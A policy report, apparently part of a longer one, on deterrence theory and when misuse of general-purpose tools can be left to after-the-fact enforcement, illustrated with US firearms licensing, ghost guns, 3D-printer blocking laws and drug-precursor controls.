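# When misuse of general-purpose technology can be left to after-the-fact law enforcement

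## When the threat of punishment prevents misuse

Almost any useful tool can hurt someone, and governments handle that risk in two ways. They let shops sell kitchen knives to nearly everyone without background checks, and rely on police and prosecutors to find and prosecute the few buyers who stab people. By contrast, they keep plutonium away from buyers altogether instead of waiting until someone builds a bomb.

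After-the-fact enforcement, which lawyers call *ex post*, means investigating, punishing or suing those responsible once a harmful act has happened. Advance control, or *ex ante*, means any measure that limits who can get or use a tool, or what it can do, before misuse occurs. Misuse is the intentional use of a tool to cause harm, so this report does not cover accidents or AI systems that act against their users' wishes.

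General-purpose technologies are the difficult cases because their harmful uses draw on the same capabilities as their many lawful ones. A knife sharp enough to carve a roast can also wound someone. Encryption that protects a patient's records can also protect a smuggler's plans, and an AI model that writes persuasive letters can write fraudulent ones. Plutonium is an easy case because hardly anyone has a lawful use for it. When millions of people use a tool lawfully and a few do serious harm with it, someone has to judge whether the threat of punishment will deter those few. Legal writers have studied that question since the eighteenth century.

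### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sorts legal methods by when the state intervenes. The state can intervene before an act by making it impossible or refusing permission for it. For example, it can fence a reservoir so that nobody can pollute the water, or deny a company authority to run a nuclear power plant. The state can also penalise a dangerous act whether or not harm followed, which is called an act-based sanction. A court might convict a man who shot at his neighbour and missed, or an inspector might fine a hotel that has no sprinklers but has never had a fire. Finally, the state can impose a penalty only if harm has occurred, which is called a harm-based sanction.

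Most familiar legal instruments fit this scheme easily. A licence comes before the act, and a suit for damages comes after the harm, because the claimant must have suffered a loss. A criminal trial can follow either the act alone or the harm. Courts convict people of attempted murder, but they punish murder more severely.

Possession offences are harder to classify. A person who carries a prohibited weapon has already committed an act, so the penalty is act-based, but the arrest comes before any stabbing he might have gone on to commit. Shavell acknowledges this complication with the example of a man who brandishes a gun and then fires it, where the police may prevent the shooting by responding to the brandishing. The test here is whether the tool has been misused. A rule that punishes people merely for having a tool limits who can have it, so it counts as advance control even though police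 and courts enforce it. Punishing an attempt counts as after-the-fact enforcement because the offender has already set out to do harm.

### Why a small chance of capture defeats a large penalty

In the standard theory of deterrence, the threat of punishment deters a person from a harmful act if p × f exceeds g, where p is the chance that a sanction follows, f is the size of the sanction, and g is what the person gains from the act, measured in the same units as f. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this approach to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern economic form to Gary Becker in 1968.

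A larger fine, f, can make up for a lower chance of capture, p. To someone who is indifferent to risk, a certain fine of $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine are the same threat. If an act does harm h and the state wants the offender's expected fine to equal that harm, the fine has to be h/p. Harm of $1,000 with a one-in-four chance of capture calls for a fine of $4,000. Becker saw that the state could save money by keeping p low and setting f high, because detectives are expensive and large fines cost the state little.

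Harsher punishment can make up for a low chance of being punished only up to a point, because the sanction, f, has a ceiling. A court cannot collect more than an offender owns or imprison him for longer than he lives. Suppose a swindler stands to make $5,000. If courts punish half of all swindlers, any sanction he would pay more than $10,000 to avoid will deter him. If they punish one in a thousand, that figure rises to $5 million. Few people have that much money to lose, and judges do not impose life sentences for $5,000 swindles. Once f reaches its ceiling, only raising p, the probability of punishment, can restore deterrence.

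The chance p is also smaller than it first appears. Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, breaks p into the chances that police apprehend the offender, that prosecutors then charge him, that a court convicts him, and that a sanction follows the conviction. These chances multiply, so if each is one half, p is one in sixteen, and if any one is close to zero, so is p. Police may know exactly who committed a crime and still pose no threat to him if he lives in a country that will not extradite him.

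The ceiling on f protects people whom lawyers call judgment-proof. They cannot pay for the harm they cause, so they have little to fear from having to pay. Shavell's encyclopedia article *liability for accidents* (2008) lists several responses: criminal liability, safety regulation, minimum assets for anyone who takes up a dangerous activity, and vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the culprit pay in his place. Vicarious liability points to intermediaries, which matter a great deal in controlling misuse. These are businesses between the tool and the harm, such as shops, banks, platforms and AI providers, and the state can give them duties. An intermediary usually has an address and money, while the person who misuses its product may have neither.

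The state can also get around the ceiling by penalising the act instead of the harm. In an example from Shavell's 2003 analysis, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the state makes him pay only when harm occurs, he has a one-in-ten chance of paying, so the expected penalty matches his gain of 50 only if he has at least 500 to lose. With assets of 300, he expects to lose only 30 and goes ahead. If the state instead imposes a fine of 100 every time someone commits the act, anyone with assets of at least 50 holds back.

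That comparison assumes that the police catch every offender. If they catch only one in five under either rule, the necessary assets rise to 250 for the sanction on the act and 2,500 for the sanction on the harm. The act-based rule still requires only a tenth of the assets, but many people now fall short of both figures.

Shavell uses this reasoning to explain why criminal law punishes attempts and the carrying of certain concealed weapons. It also explains why a person with a pocket knife in his coat might well face no penalty, because the expected harm is too small. An act-based rule requires officials to know which acts are dangerous, and most dangerous acts never hurt anyone. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge every careless act instead of every injury, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases. He calls much of this part of his analysis conjectural, but it is hard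 to dispute that the caseload would grow.

Even a well-run system of punishment leaves some crime undeterred. Polinsky and Shavell show that in their basic model, where fines are the sanction, the best policy sets the expected fine somewhat below the harm. Raising it to equal the harm would deter only offenders who gain almost as much as their victims lose, which would achieve little and take up police time. Some economists object to counting a criminal's gain as a benefit to society, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving it out calls for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. Policing would still cost money, so a government that relies on punishment accepts some misuse, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single case can do.

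### Being caught matters more than the length of the sentence

Actual offenders respond very differently to the size of the penalty and the chance of capture, although doubling either has exactly the same effect in the formula. Nagin, who teaches public policy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reach a similar view from the economics literature in *Criminal Deterrence*. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

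Nagin relies on five studies of the severity of punishment that he considers convincing, and two of them found a deterrent effect. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of jail got people to pay overdue court fines, even though the jail terms were short. In California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more, arrest rates among people with two such convictions were about 20% lower than among similar people with one. Those sentences probably cost far more than preventing the crimes was worth.

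The other three studies found little evidence that harsher punishment deterred crime. Richmond, Virginia, began sending felons who committed gun crimes to federal courts, which imposed far longer sentences, but this had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not drop measurably at 18, when adult penalties begin. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour. Nagin infers that most of the deterrent effect comes from the early part of a sentence, and that adding years to an already long one has little or no effect.

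Certainty would count for more than severity partly because f includes more than the sentence. A person who is arrested can lose his job and his family's good opinion, whatever a judge later decides. Criminals also know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice. If a legislature adds five years to a sentence, few of them may hear about it. Still, even a certain punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people, and those who paid their overdue fines did so because they faced jail.

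Most of the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns police whom offenders can see, which limits how far it applies to the misuse of tools. When terror alerts brought extra officers to the Mall area of Washington, D.C., crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin calls these officers sentinels, who avert a crime by being there. He finds little strong evidence that officers deter crime by catching the culprit afterwards, and he thinks better investigation probably does not raise the risk of capture much. Patrols don't see someone mixing chemicals in a garage or sending fraudulent messages abroad from a flat, so any deterrence by police would have to come from the fear of being investigated later.

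An episode from wartime Denmark is consistent with this worry. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. According to one account that Nagin cites, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. Perhaps something other than patrols had kept fraud in check, but the episode does not show what.

More recent evidence, also from Denmark, suggests that investigation can deter crime even without a visible officer. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, studied a large expansion of the country's DNA database. Offenders whose DNA the police had registered were up to 42% less likely to offend again within a year. The expansion also made police more likely to identify those who did. From these two effects, Anker and colleagues estimate that a 1% higher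 probability of detection cuts crime by more than 2%, which is a large response to a purely investigative tool. However, the people in the study had already come to the attention of the police and had a sample on file, and a first-time offender who believes he is anonymous has much less reason to fear detection.

People respond to the risk of punishment that they perceive. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review by a Yale social psychologist, describes a publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced the offence until drivers realised that their chance of being caught was still low. The review also cites an estimate by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a risk below about 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. This threshold probably doesn't hold everywhere, since doubling a patrol reduces crime without bringing the chance of arrest for each offence anywhere near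 30%. If it did, after-the-fact enforcement would do little to deter the many offences that carry a much smaller risk. The estimate is best taken as a warning that small risks may weigh less with offenders than p × f implies.

Deterrence also depends on the offender's motive. Tyler reports that it works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, and fails for crimes committed in the heat of the moment. He also reports, on evidence he admits is not well developed, that terrorists are not usually influenced mainly by costs and benefits, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to stop them. Imprisonment can still prevent crime by keeping the offender off the street, but Tyler puts the effect on the overall crime rate at only about 6%, because someone else usually takes up the opportunity, as when a drug dealer is jailed. A lone poisoner might not be so easily replaced,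 but his imprisonment would come too late to protect his first victims.

Some scholars think even these findings are overstated. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that researchers usually study the certainty, severity or speed of punishment separately, although every punishment combines all three and they interact. A harsher sentence may deter a fair amount of crime when capture is likely but none when it is unlikely. They think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. The review article *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) counts at least 13 ways in which punishment can influence offending, 8 of which increase it, and finds the evidence on many of them inconclusive. The criticism is fair, and it applies most to precise claims about how much a given penalty achieves. It applies less to the narrower claim that a threat that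 is almost never carried out deters few people, which both the formula and the field studies support.

### What carries over from accidents to crime

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when society should let accident victims sue and when it should regulate in advance. He says the answer depends on four things: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment usually call for direct constraints. Some of this reasoning changes when harm is deliberate, because Shavell was studying carelessness.

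The argument about who knows the risk applies only partly to deliberate misuse. If officials cannot tell how likely it is that someone will step on an exposed live wire, they do better to wait and make the person responsible pay for any injury. If they know that an insecticide causes cancer and the person spraying it does not, they do better to ban it, because a threat of punishment cannot deter someone who is unaware of the danger. A poisoner, however, knows that the poison is dangerous and is counting on it. Officials don't know his intentions, and neither does the shop that serves him. That is a strong reason to wait when nearly every buyer is innocent, but a weak one when few people have an innocent reason to buy.

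Offenders' inability to pay is an even bigger problem for deterring crime than for deterring accidents. Car thieves, in Shavell's example, tend to have little personal wealth. Unlike accident law, criminal law can threaten prison, which can deter even people with no money. Because prison burdens both the state and the prisoner, Polinsky and Shavell would use it only once fines have taken all the offender can pay. The threat of prison still doesn't deter a person who expects to die in his own attack, and it does little to stop someone already willing to risk a life sentence for killing one person from killing a hundred.

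For crime, the chance of escaping suit becomes the problem of attribution, which is finding out who committed an act well enough to act on it. In a typical car accident, the victim knows or can easily learn who hit him, and Shavell thinks this is why the state can leave such cases to private lawsuits. Criminals hide and may retaliate against people who expose them, so identifying them falls to public police forces with fingerprint records and powers of arrest. In theory, courts could make up for failures of attribution by raising the penalty, f, on the few offenders they catch, but they would soon reach the ceiling on f.

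The argument about administrative cost also applies to criminal punishment. A rule that applies only after someone is hurt creates no enforcement work in other cases. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this gives the negligence rule, under which a careless person pays for the harm he causes, a built-in saving in enforcement costs over regulation. To prevent all bad driving, the state would have to put a police officer in every car. But a criminal case costs far more than checking a licence, and the saving depends on cases being rare. Prevention is sometimes cheaper, as with a reservoir, where building a fence costs less than posting guards around it to arrest polluters.

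A government can use both approaches. Shavell (1984) finds in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that either method can be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than using one. In fire safety, for example, inspectors can check that a restaurant has sprinklers, while the fear of a lawsuit encourages the owner to clear away oily rags that inspectors won't see. People who misuse tools would be prosecuted either way, so the open question is whether prosecution is enough by itself or also needs advance control.

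### What a licence has to achieve

Suppose a tool has 1 million users, 40 of whom misuse it even though the law punishes misuse. The government considers a licence that would cost each user $50 in fees, time and trouble, and would stop 20 of the 40. The licence would cost $50 million in all, or $2.5 million for each misuse prevented, so it is worthwhile only if each of those misuses would have done more than $2.5 million of harm. It would probably be worthwhile if misuse could kill a dozen people, but not if it emptied a savings account. Writers on AI law have put this comparison into a more general formula.

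The 40 in this example are the people whom the threat of punishment failed to deter. People who were tempted but deterred aren't counted, because the law has already stopped them without burdening other users. Advance control is therefore justified only if the benefit of stopping the remaining 40 outweighs the burden on everyone else. This is why tools with very many lawful users and few criminal ones often stay on open sale, even when the crimes are serious.

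A narrower licence can change the result. Suppose the government requires a licence only for the 10,000 people who buy the tool in large quantities, and that they include all 20 people whom the original licence would stop. The cost falls to $500,000, so the licence is now worth its cost if each misuse does more than $25,000 of harm. The narrower licence has greater targetedness, which is the degree to which a measure stops misuse without stopping lawful use. Much of the practical argument over advance control is about which features, like bulk buying, separate misusers from everyone else.

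Displacement, in which offenders switch to another tool, supplier or place when the state restricts one, works in the other direction. If 15 of the 20 people whom the original licence stops do the same damage with something else, the licence has prevented only 5 misuses, and each of those would have had to cause more than $10 million of harm to justify the licence. Estimates that count only misuse of the restricted tool will therefore overstate the restriction's benefit.

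The sums also depend on having somewhere to check the licence. This point of control must be a step that misusers cannot easily avoid and that few enough parties run for rules to be enforced there. A shop counter can serve as one when few shops stock the product and nobody can make it at home. Such a point is harder to find for software. Some AI companies run their models on their own computers and can refuse a request or close an account. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or alter the model without the developer's supervision. Once copies have spread, the developer can no longer refuse anyone access.

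### What has to be true for punishment to be enough

To safely leave a tool on open sale and pursue only those who misuse it, a government must first be able to identify them. Otherwise the chance of punishment is zero, and no penalty will deter anyone. The people tempted to misuse the tool must also be responsive to threats. A fraudster weighing his profit usually is, but a man in a rage or someone who wants to die for a cause mostly is not.

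Because no threat of punishment deters all misuse, the harm must be something courts and insurers can repair, or must at least be limited. A bank can refund stolen money, and a court can order the thief to repay it. But when a single success could kill thousands, no sentence is proportionate to the act, and the undeterred cases that are acceptable under deterrence theory become unacceptable.

The volume of misuse must stay within the capacity of the police. This condition can fail quickly, because each case that detectives drop lowers the risk for the next offender and so encourages more misuse. There must also be time to react, either between the dangerous act and the harm, so that police can intervene, or between the first few cases and widespread misuse, so that legislators and companies can respond. Finally, enforcement must work across borders, because an offender abroad who is beyond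 the reach of any court is as safe from punishment as one whom nobody has identified.

Failure on these points makes a case for advance control, but does not show that it would work. To work, it needs a point of control that misusers cannot avoid by changing supplier or making the controlled item themselves. The burden on lawful users must also be tolerable, including fees, delays, loss of privacy, and the worthwhile projects that people abandon because getting a licence is too much trouble.

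## Firearms: prosecuting shooters and licensing buyers

A gun that fires reliably is useful for hunting, target shooting and self-defence, but also for murder. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned about 393 million guns in 2017. *Unsolved Shootings* (Cook 2026), a policy brief by an economist at Duke University, reports that criminals shot about 75,000 people in the United States in 2024, 15,000 of them fatally. Even if they used a different gun for each victim, they used only about one in every 5,000 guns.

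### Open sale and long sentences

Federal law lets most American adults buy as many guns as they like without a licence. Commercial dealers must have a federal licence, keep records of their sales, and check each buyer against government records before handing over a gun. The check is meant to stop sales to people barred from having guns, such as convicted felons. Federal law doesn't require a check when a private owner sells to someone in the same state, although some states do. Someone who fires a gun during a federal crime of violence faces at least ten extra years in prison, and a felon who merely has a gun faces up to 15.

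Canada licenses gun owners. Anyone who wants a gun must first pass a safety course, give references and answer questions about violence and mental illness. First-time applicants must also wait at least 28 days. The licence lasts five years, during which police computers check holders' names against new police reports every day. Since 2022 Canada has also stopped most handgun sales to individuals.

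An American dealer only has to check whether a buyer is on a list of barred people, while a Canadian buyer has to show that he is fit to own a gun. Canada's gun homicide rate is far lower, but Canada had fewer handguns and less violent crime to begin with, so comparing the two countries cannot show how much licensing contributes to the difference. American states that have adopted or dropped licensing offer better evidence.

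### How often police catch the shooter

In 2024 US police made an arrest in 46.5% of fatal shootings, by Cook's count from FBI data. They closed another 5.6% by what the FBI calls exceptional means, for example because the suspect had died or the prosecutor refused the case. That leaves 47.9% unsolved. Police made an arrest in only 31% of shootings that the victim survived.

The rate has probably risen since. Police cleared about 66.5% of all murders in 2025, according to Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026). About 72% of those murders involved a gun, and gun murders are harder to solve than others, so their clearance rate was presumably lower. Part of the improvement may come from lighter caseloads, since murders fell by an estimated 18.1% in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

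The homicide figures overstate p, the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition, because a person who fires at someone cannot know whether the victim will die. Cook cites research by the law professor Franklin Zimring, who found that fatal and non-fatal shootings have much the same motives and circumstances, so whether the victim survives is largely luck. Police made an arrest in about 35% of the 2024 shootings, fatal and non-fatal combined. The chance of conviction is lower. In Durham, North Carolina, 16% of non-fatal shootings between 2017 and 2021 led to an arrest and 11% led to a prosecution.

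That is still a serious threat to anyone who weighs the risk. If p were one in four and the sentence 20 years, the expected penalty would be five years in prison, far more than most robberies or quarrels are worth. But many shooters are angry, frightened of a rival or sure they won't be caught, and adding years to an already long sentence does little to deter them.

The chance of arrest also varies widely between cities. In Chicago in 2016, police made arrests in 26% of fatal shootings and 5% of non-fatal ones. In Washington, D.C., they closed 80% of gun homicides in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's *DC Index Violent Crime categories and non-fatal shootings*. The Washington figure may be somewhat too high, since closures of older cases can push such rates up, and the same table gives a rate of 136% for homicides with knives. Even so, the same national penalty is a much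 weaker threat in some cities than in others.

Governments can raise p by spending money on it. Chicago opened centres where trained officers collect and analyse video for detectives, and the share of homicides that led to an arrest and prosecution rose from 18% in 2018 to 25% in 2020. Cook, who led the evaluation, says he cannot prove that the centres caused the increase, but clearance rates elsewhere were falling at the time. Many surviving victims refuse to talk to the police, and an Indianapolis programme that offers them help seems to have made more of them cooperate.

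Cook complains, with some justification, that people who treat gun violence as a public health problem tend to overlook the work of detectives. Police crackdowns on particular gangs, and programmes that warn gang members of specific consequences, have reduced violence among people whom outsiders assume cannot be deterred. A conviction also bars the offender from buying guns, so background checks depend partly on detectives solving earlier crimes.

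### Attackers who expect to die

Better detective work cannot deter a shooter who plans to die before he can be arrested, because for him the penalty, f, is close to zero whatever the law says. The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley compiled a database of American public mass shootings since 1966 and found that about 70% of the attackers were suicidal before or during the attack. Such shootings account for a very small share of gun deaths, but one attacker can kill dozens of people.

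In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired into a concert crowd, killing 60 people, and shot himself before police reached him. He had no criminal record and had bought his guns legally, so background checks gave no reason to refuse him. But he had bought more than 55 guns in the preceding year, most of them rifles. Dealers must tell federal authorities when someone buys several handguns within a few days. A similar rule for certain rifles applies only in the four states on the Mexican border, which do not include Nevada. Nobody knows whether a report would have led to anything, since collectors also buy many guns, but bulk buying was one of the few warning signs a seller could have seen.

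Some states now let a judge temporarily take guns away from a person who appears dangerous, before he has committed any crime. California courts issued such orders against 1,727 people in 2024, according to *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's office credits the orders with preventing 58 threatened mass shootings in their first three years, though that count must include some threats that would never have been carried out. The orders burden only the people a court has singled out, and they can stop an attacker who doesn't fear punishment, but only if someone notices and reports him.

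### The evidence from Connecticut and Missouri

Under a permit-to-purchase law, a buyer needs a permit from the authorities before anyone may sell him a gun. He usually applies in person, often to the police. Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to have a permit and at least eight hours of safety training in 1995.

*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph et al., 2015) estimated the law's effect using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match Connecticut's homicide record before the law. Over the first ten years of the law, Connecticut had about 40% fewer gun homicides than this mix, and that difference is the estimated effect. Homicides by other means showed no similar drop, which is some evidence that a general decline in violence was not the cause.

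In 2007, Missouri's legislature repealed a law that had required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014), in *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides*, compared the state's death records with those of other states from 1999 to 2010. They estimated that the repeal raised the gun homicide rate by 1.09 per 100,000 people a year, or 23%. Homicides without guns did not show a similar rise.

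McCourt and colleagues (2020) revisited both states with data through 2017 in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States*. The estimated benefit in Connecticut shrank to 28%, while the estimated harm in Missouri grew to 47%. Both estimates kept the same direction, but they are rough, since a few more years of data changed them this much. The researchers also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks without requiring a permit, and found no consistent reduction in gun deaths there.

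California's experience was similar. In 1991 it began requiring background checks on nearly all gun sales, including private ones, and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from having guns. *California's Comprehensive Background Check and Misdemeanor Violence Prohibition Policies and Firearm Mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2019) also used a synthetic control and found no net change in gun homicides over the next ten years. Gun suicides fell, but other suicides fell by a similar amount.

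One plausible reason a permit would work where a check at the sale did not is that it moves the check from the seller to the police. A private seller can skip a background check, and a buyer acting for someone else only has to fill in a form in a shop. Applying to the police in person, perhaps with fingerprints, is more daunting. Training and waiting also put off people who want a gun in a hurry. The studies don't separate these explanations, so nobody can say which part of the permit makes it effective.

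RAND, a research organisation that has reviewed American gun studies for a decade, published the final scheduled edition of its review in January 2026. The review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, and RAND is now more confident that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall (RAND, 2026). RAND gives its top rating, "supportive", to laws that require owners to store guns away from children, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty.

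RAND rates the evidence for background checks higher than the California study would suggest. An earlier edition of its review, described in RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), found moderate evidence, its second-highest rating, that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. Reviewers also disagree about the strength of the evidence on permits. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*, a guide for local officials, says there is strong evidence that licensing reduces gun homicides and suicides, a firmer conclusion than RAND's "may".

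### Few states, other weapons and lawful owners

Critics of the permit studies point out that the best-known results come from only two states. Rhode Island made up most of the synthetic Connecticut used for comparison, so a few unusual years there could make Connecticut's law look effective. Missouri widened its self-defence law the same year it dropped permits, and violence in St. Louis rose after the 2014 unrest in nearby Ferguson. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the RAND review, told The Trace (2024), a gun-violence news outlet, that it is "really hard to say" what one of the laws RAND studied would do in a state that adopted it.

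The researchers can reply that adopting a permit law and repealing one were followed by opposite changes, as expected if permits matter. The 2014 Missouri study also found an increase, even though it ended before Ferguson. Neither point rules out coincidence. Permits probably save lives, but the 28% and 47% estimates are a poor basis for predicting how many they would save in Texas.

Another worry is substitution, since someone who cannot get a gun might kill with a knife, and someone who cannot buy from a dealer might buy on the street. Killings with knives count toward total homicides but not gun homicides, so RAND's conclusion about the total matters more. Knife attacks are also less likely to kill than shootings, so an attacker who switches weapons may still do less damage.

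The possibility that buyers will switch suppliers is a stronger objection. Of the guns that police recovered in California and traced in 2025, 42% came from dealers in other states, according to figures from the governor's office in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Some of those guns came with people who moved to California, and others reached buyers whom a Californian dealer would have turned away. The effect of a gun law in one state is therefore a poor guide to what the same law would do nationally, and probably understates it.

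Lawful owners object to the burden of permits. Every applicant spends time and money, and a person with a violent ex-partner may not be able to wait weeks for a gun. In the United States, permit laws must also comply with the Second Amendment, which protects a right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. Permit laws have survived so far. A federal appeals court upheld Maryland's law, which requires fingerprints and four hours of training, in 2024, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. California now has its own four-hour course, and Zinshteyn (2026), in *Newsom signs new gun control laws*, expects some of the state's latest measures to be challenged in court.

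Defenders of licensing answer that most applicants get their permit and lose only some time, while a few of the people licensing stops would have killed someone. But someone who thinks owning a gun is a basic right will not accept a calculation that treats the permit requirement as only an inconvenience.

### Guns without a dealer or a serial number

Homemade "ghost guns" weaken checks on buyers and make shootings harder to investigate. A person who makes a gun at home avoids the dealer's check, and the gun usually has no serial number. Police use serial numbers to trace a gun from its manufacturer through the dealer to its first buyer. The first buyer is often not the shooter, but he gives detectives somewhere to start.

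Police told federal authorities they had recovered about 1,600 homemade guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to the Associated Press report *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). Some of that growth may reflect better reporting. In California, the number fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025.

Many of these guns began as kits that companies sold online without background checks. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, ruled that some kits and unfinished parts count as firearms under the Gun Control Act of 1968, so companies selling them would have to get licences, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers. Sellers and gun owners sued, arguing that a kit of parts is not a firearm.

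The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Act covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that at least some kits plainly fit that description. That was enough to defeat the challengers, because they had attacked the whole rule instead of its use against a particular product. The Court left open how incomplete a kit must be to escape the Act. It did not rule on the Second Amendment or on whether gun design files are protected speech.

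The ruling let the government regulate companies that sell gun kits. This is well targeted, because hardly anyone buys a gun kit except to make a gun. But it does nothing about someone who downloads a design and prints the parts. Design files are already online, and nobody can recall them. The only other business that lawmakers can easily regulate is the one that sells the printer.

### Printers that refuse to print gun parts

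The world has more than 3 million 3D printers, and people use them to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts. Lawmakers in three states have tried to require software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and refuses close matches.

New York passed the first such law in May 2026. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers both 3D printers and computer-guided machines that cut shapes out of solid material. It gives a working group of experts a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and then gives a state agency nine months to write the rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the agency does not have to write rules until they decide that it is. Lieb reports that the requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest.

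California's governor signed a weaker version on September 26, 2026. An earlier draft would have required manufacturers to vouch for each model, banned sales of unlisted printers from December 2029, and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The final law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), ties the sales ban to a technical standard from ASTM International, a private organization. Starting by July 2027, state officials will check every three months whether ASTM has published the standard. If it has not done so by July 1, 2029, they can stop checking, and there will be no standard on which to base the ban.

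Washington's blocking bill, which would have applied to printers from July 2027, died in committee. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on March 12, 2026. Legislators instead passed a companion bill that targets people who intend to make guns and leaves ordinary printing alone, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. The governor signed it on March 24, according to the gun-control group Everytown (2026). As of early December 2026, two of the three states have a blocking law, but neither law yet prevents printers from printing anything they could print before.

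People in the industry disagree about whether the software can work. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. *California* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), cites 3D-printing professionals who say that blocking software does not exist and cannot be built. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the bills but says they won't work, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Criminals could also use one of the millions of printers already sold.

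Wrong refusals are the other difficulty. Suppose people in a state print 10 million harmless objects a year and 1,000 gun parts. Software that catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly refuses 0.5% of everything else would stop 900 gun parts and 50,000 harmless objects. Each wrong refusal might waste only an hour of someone's time, so the software could be worth requiring if the 900 correct refusals prevented guns, but not if most of those people found another printer. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that harmless pipes could look like gun parts, and that sending designs to an online service for checking would expose private work. *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) objects that the requirement affects every artist, researcher, engineer and hobbyist in the state.

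Supporters of the software can reasonably argue that even if determined criminals and skilled gunmakers get round it, a teenager with a cheap printer may give up the first time it blocks a print. Gun-control advocates worry particularly about children and people with felony convictions, who cannot legally buy a gun. Washington's approach spares other printer users the software, but it can deter the teenager only if he thinks the police will find out what he prints at home.

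## Chemicals used to make drugs and explosives

People who make drugs or bombs use up their ingredients, called precursors, and have to get more. A new rule on sales can therefore affect them, whereas a new rule on gun sales does nothing about the hundreds of millions of guns already in American homes, which can last for decades. Many precursors are ordinary products. Shampoo, disinfectant, printer ink and nail polish remover can all contain low concentrations of explosives precursors, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018).

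Nearly all buyers of these chemicals are honest, but governments still restrict the sale of some of them, partly because they come from few places. Illegal laboratories have long made the strong stimulant methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of common cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that producing either ingredient takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Illegal laboratories therefore depend on a small number of factories and on the wholesalers and shops those factories supply.

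A purchase for misuse can also stand out. Someone supplying a drug laboratory needs far more cold tablets than someone with a cold, and householders rarely need chemicals as strong as those factories use to treat metal. A seller who notices an unusual quantity or strength can alert the police before anyone is hurt.

The harm from misusing these chemicals can be too great to leave to the courts. In Manchester in 2017, a suicide bomber with a homemade device killed 22 people at a concert. Companies that screen DNA orders and AI providers that check their customers rely on similar reasoning.

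### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 a US government effort to reduce the supply of methamphetamine precursors caused a sudden shortage of the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

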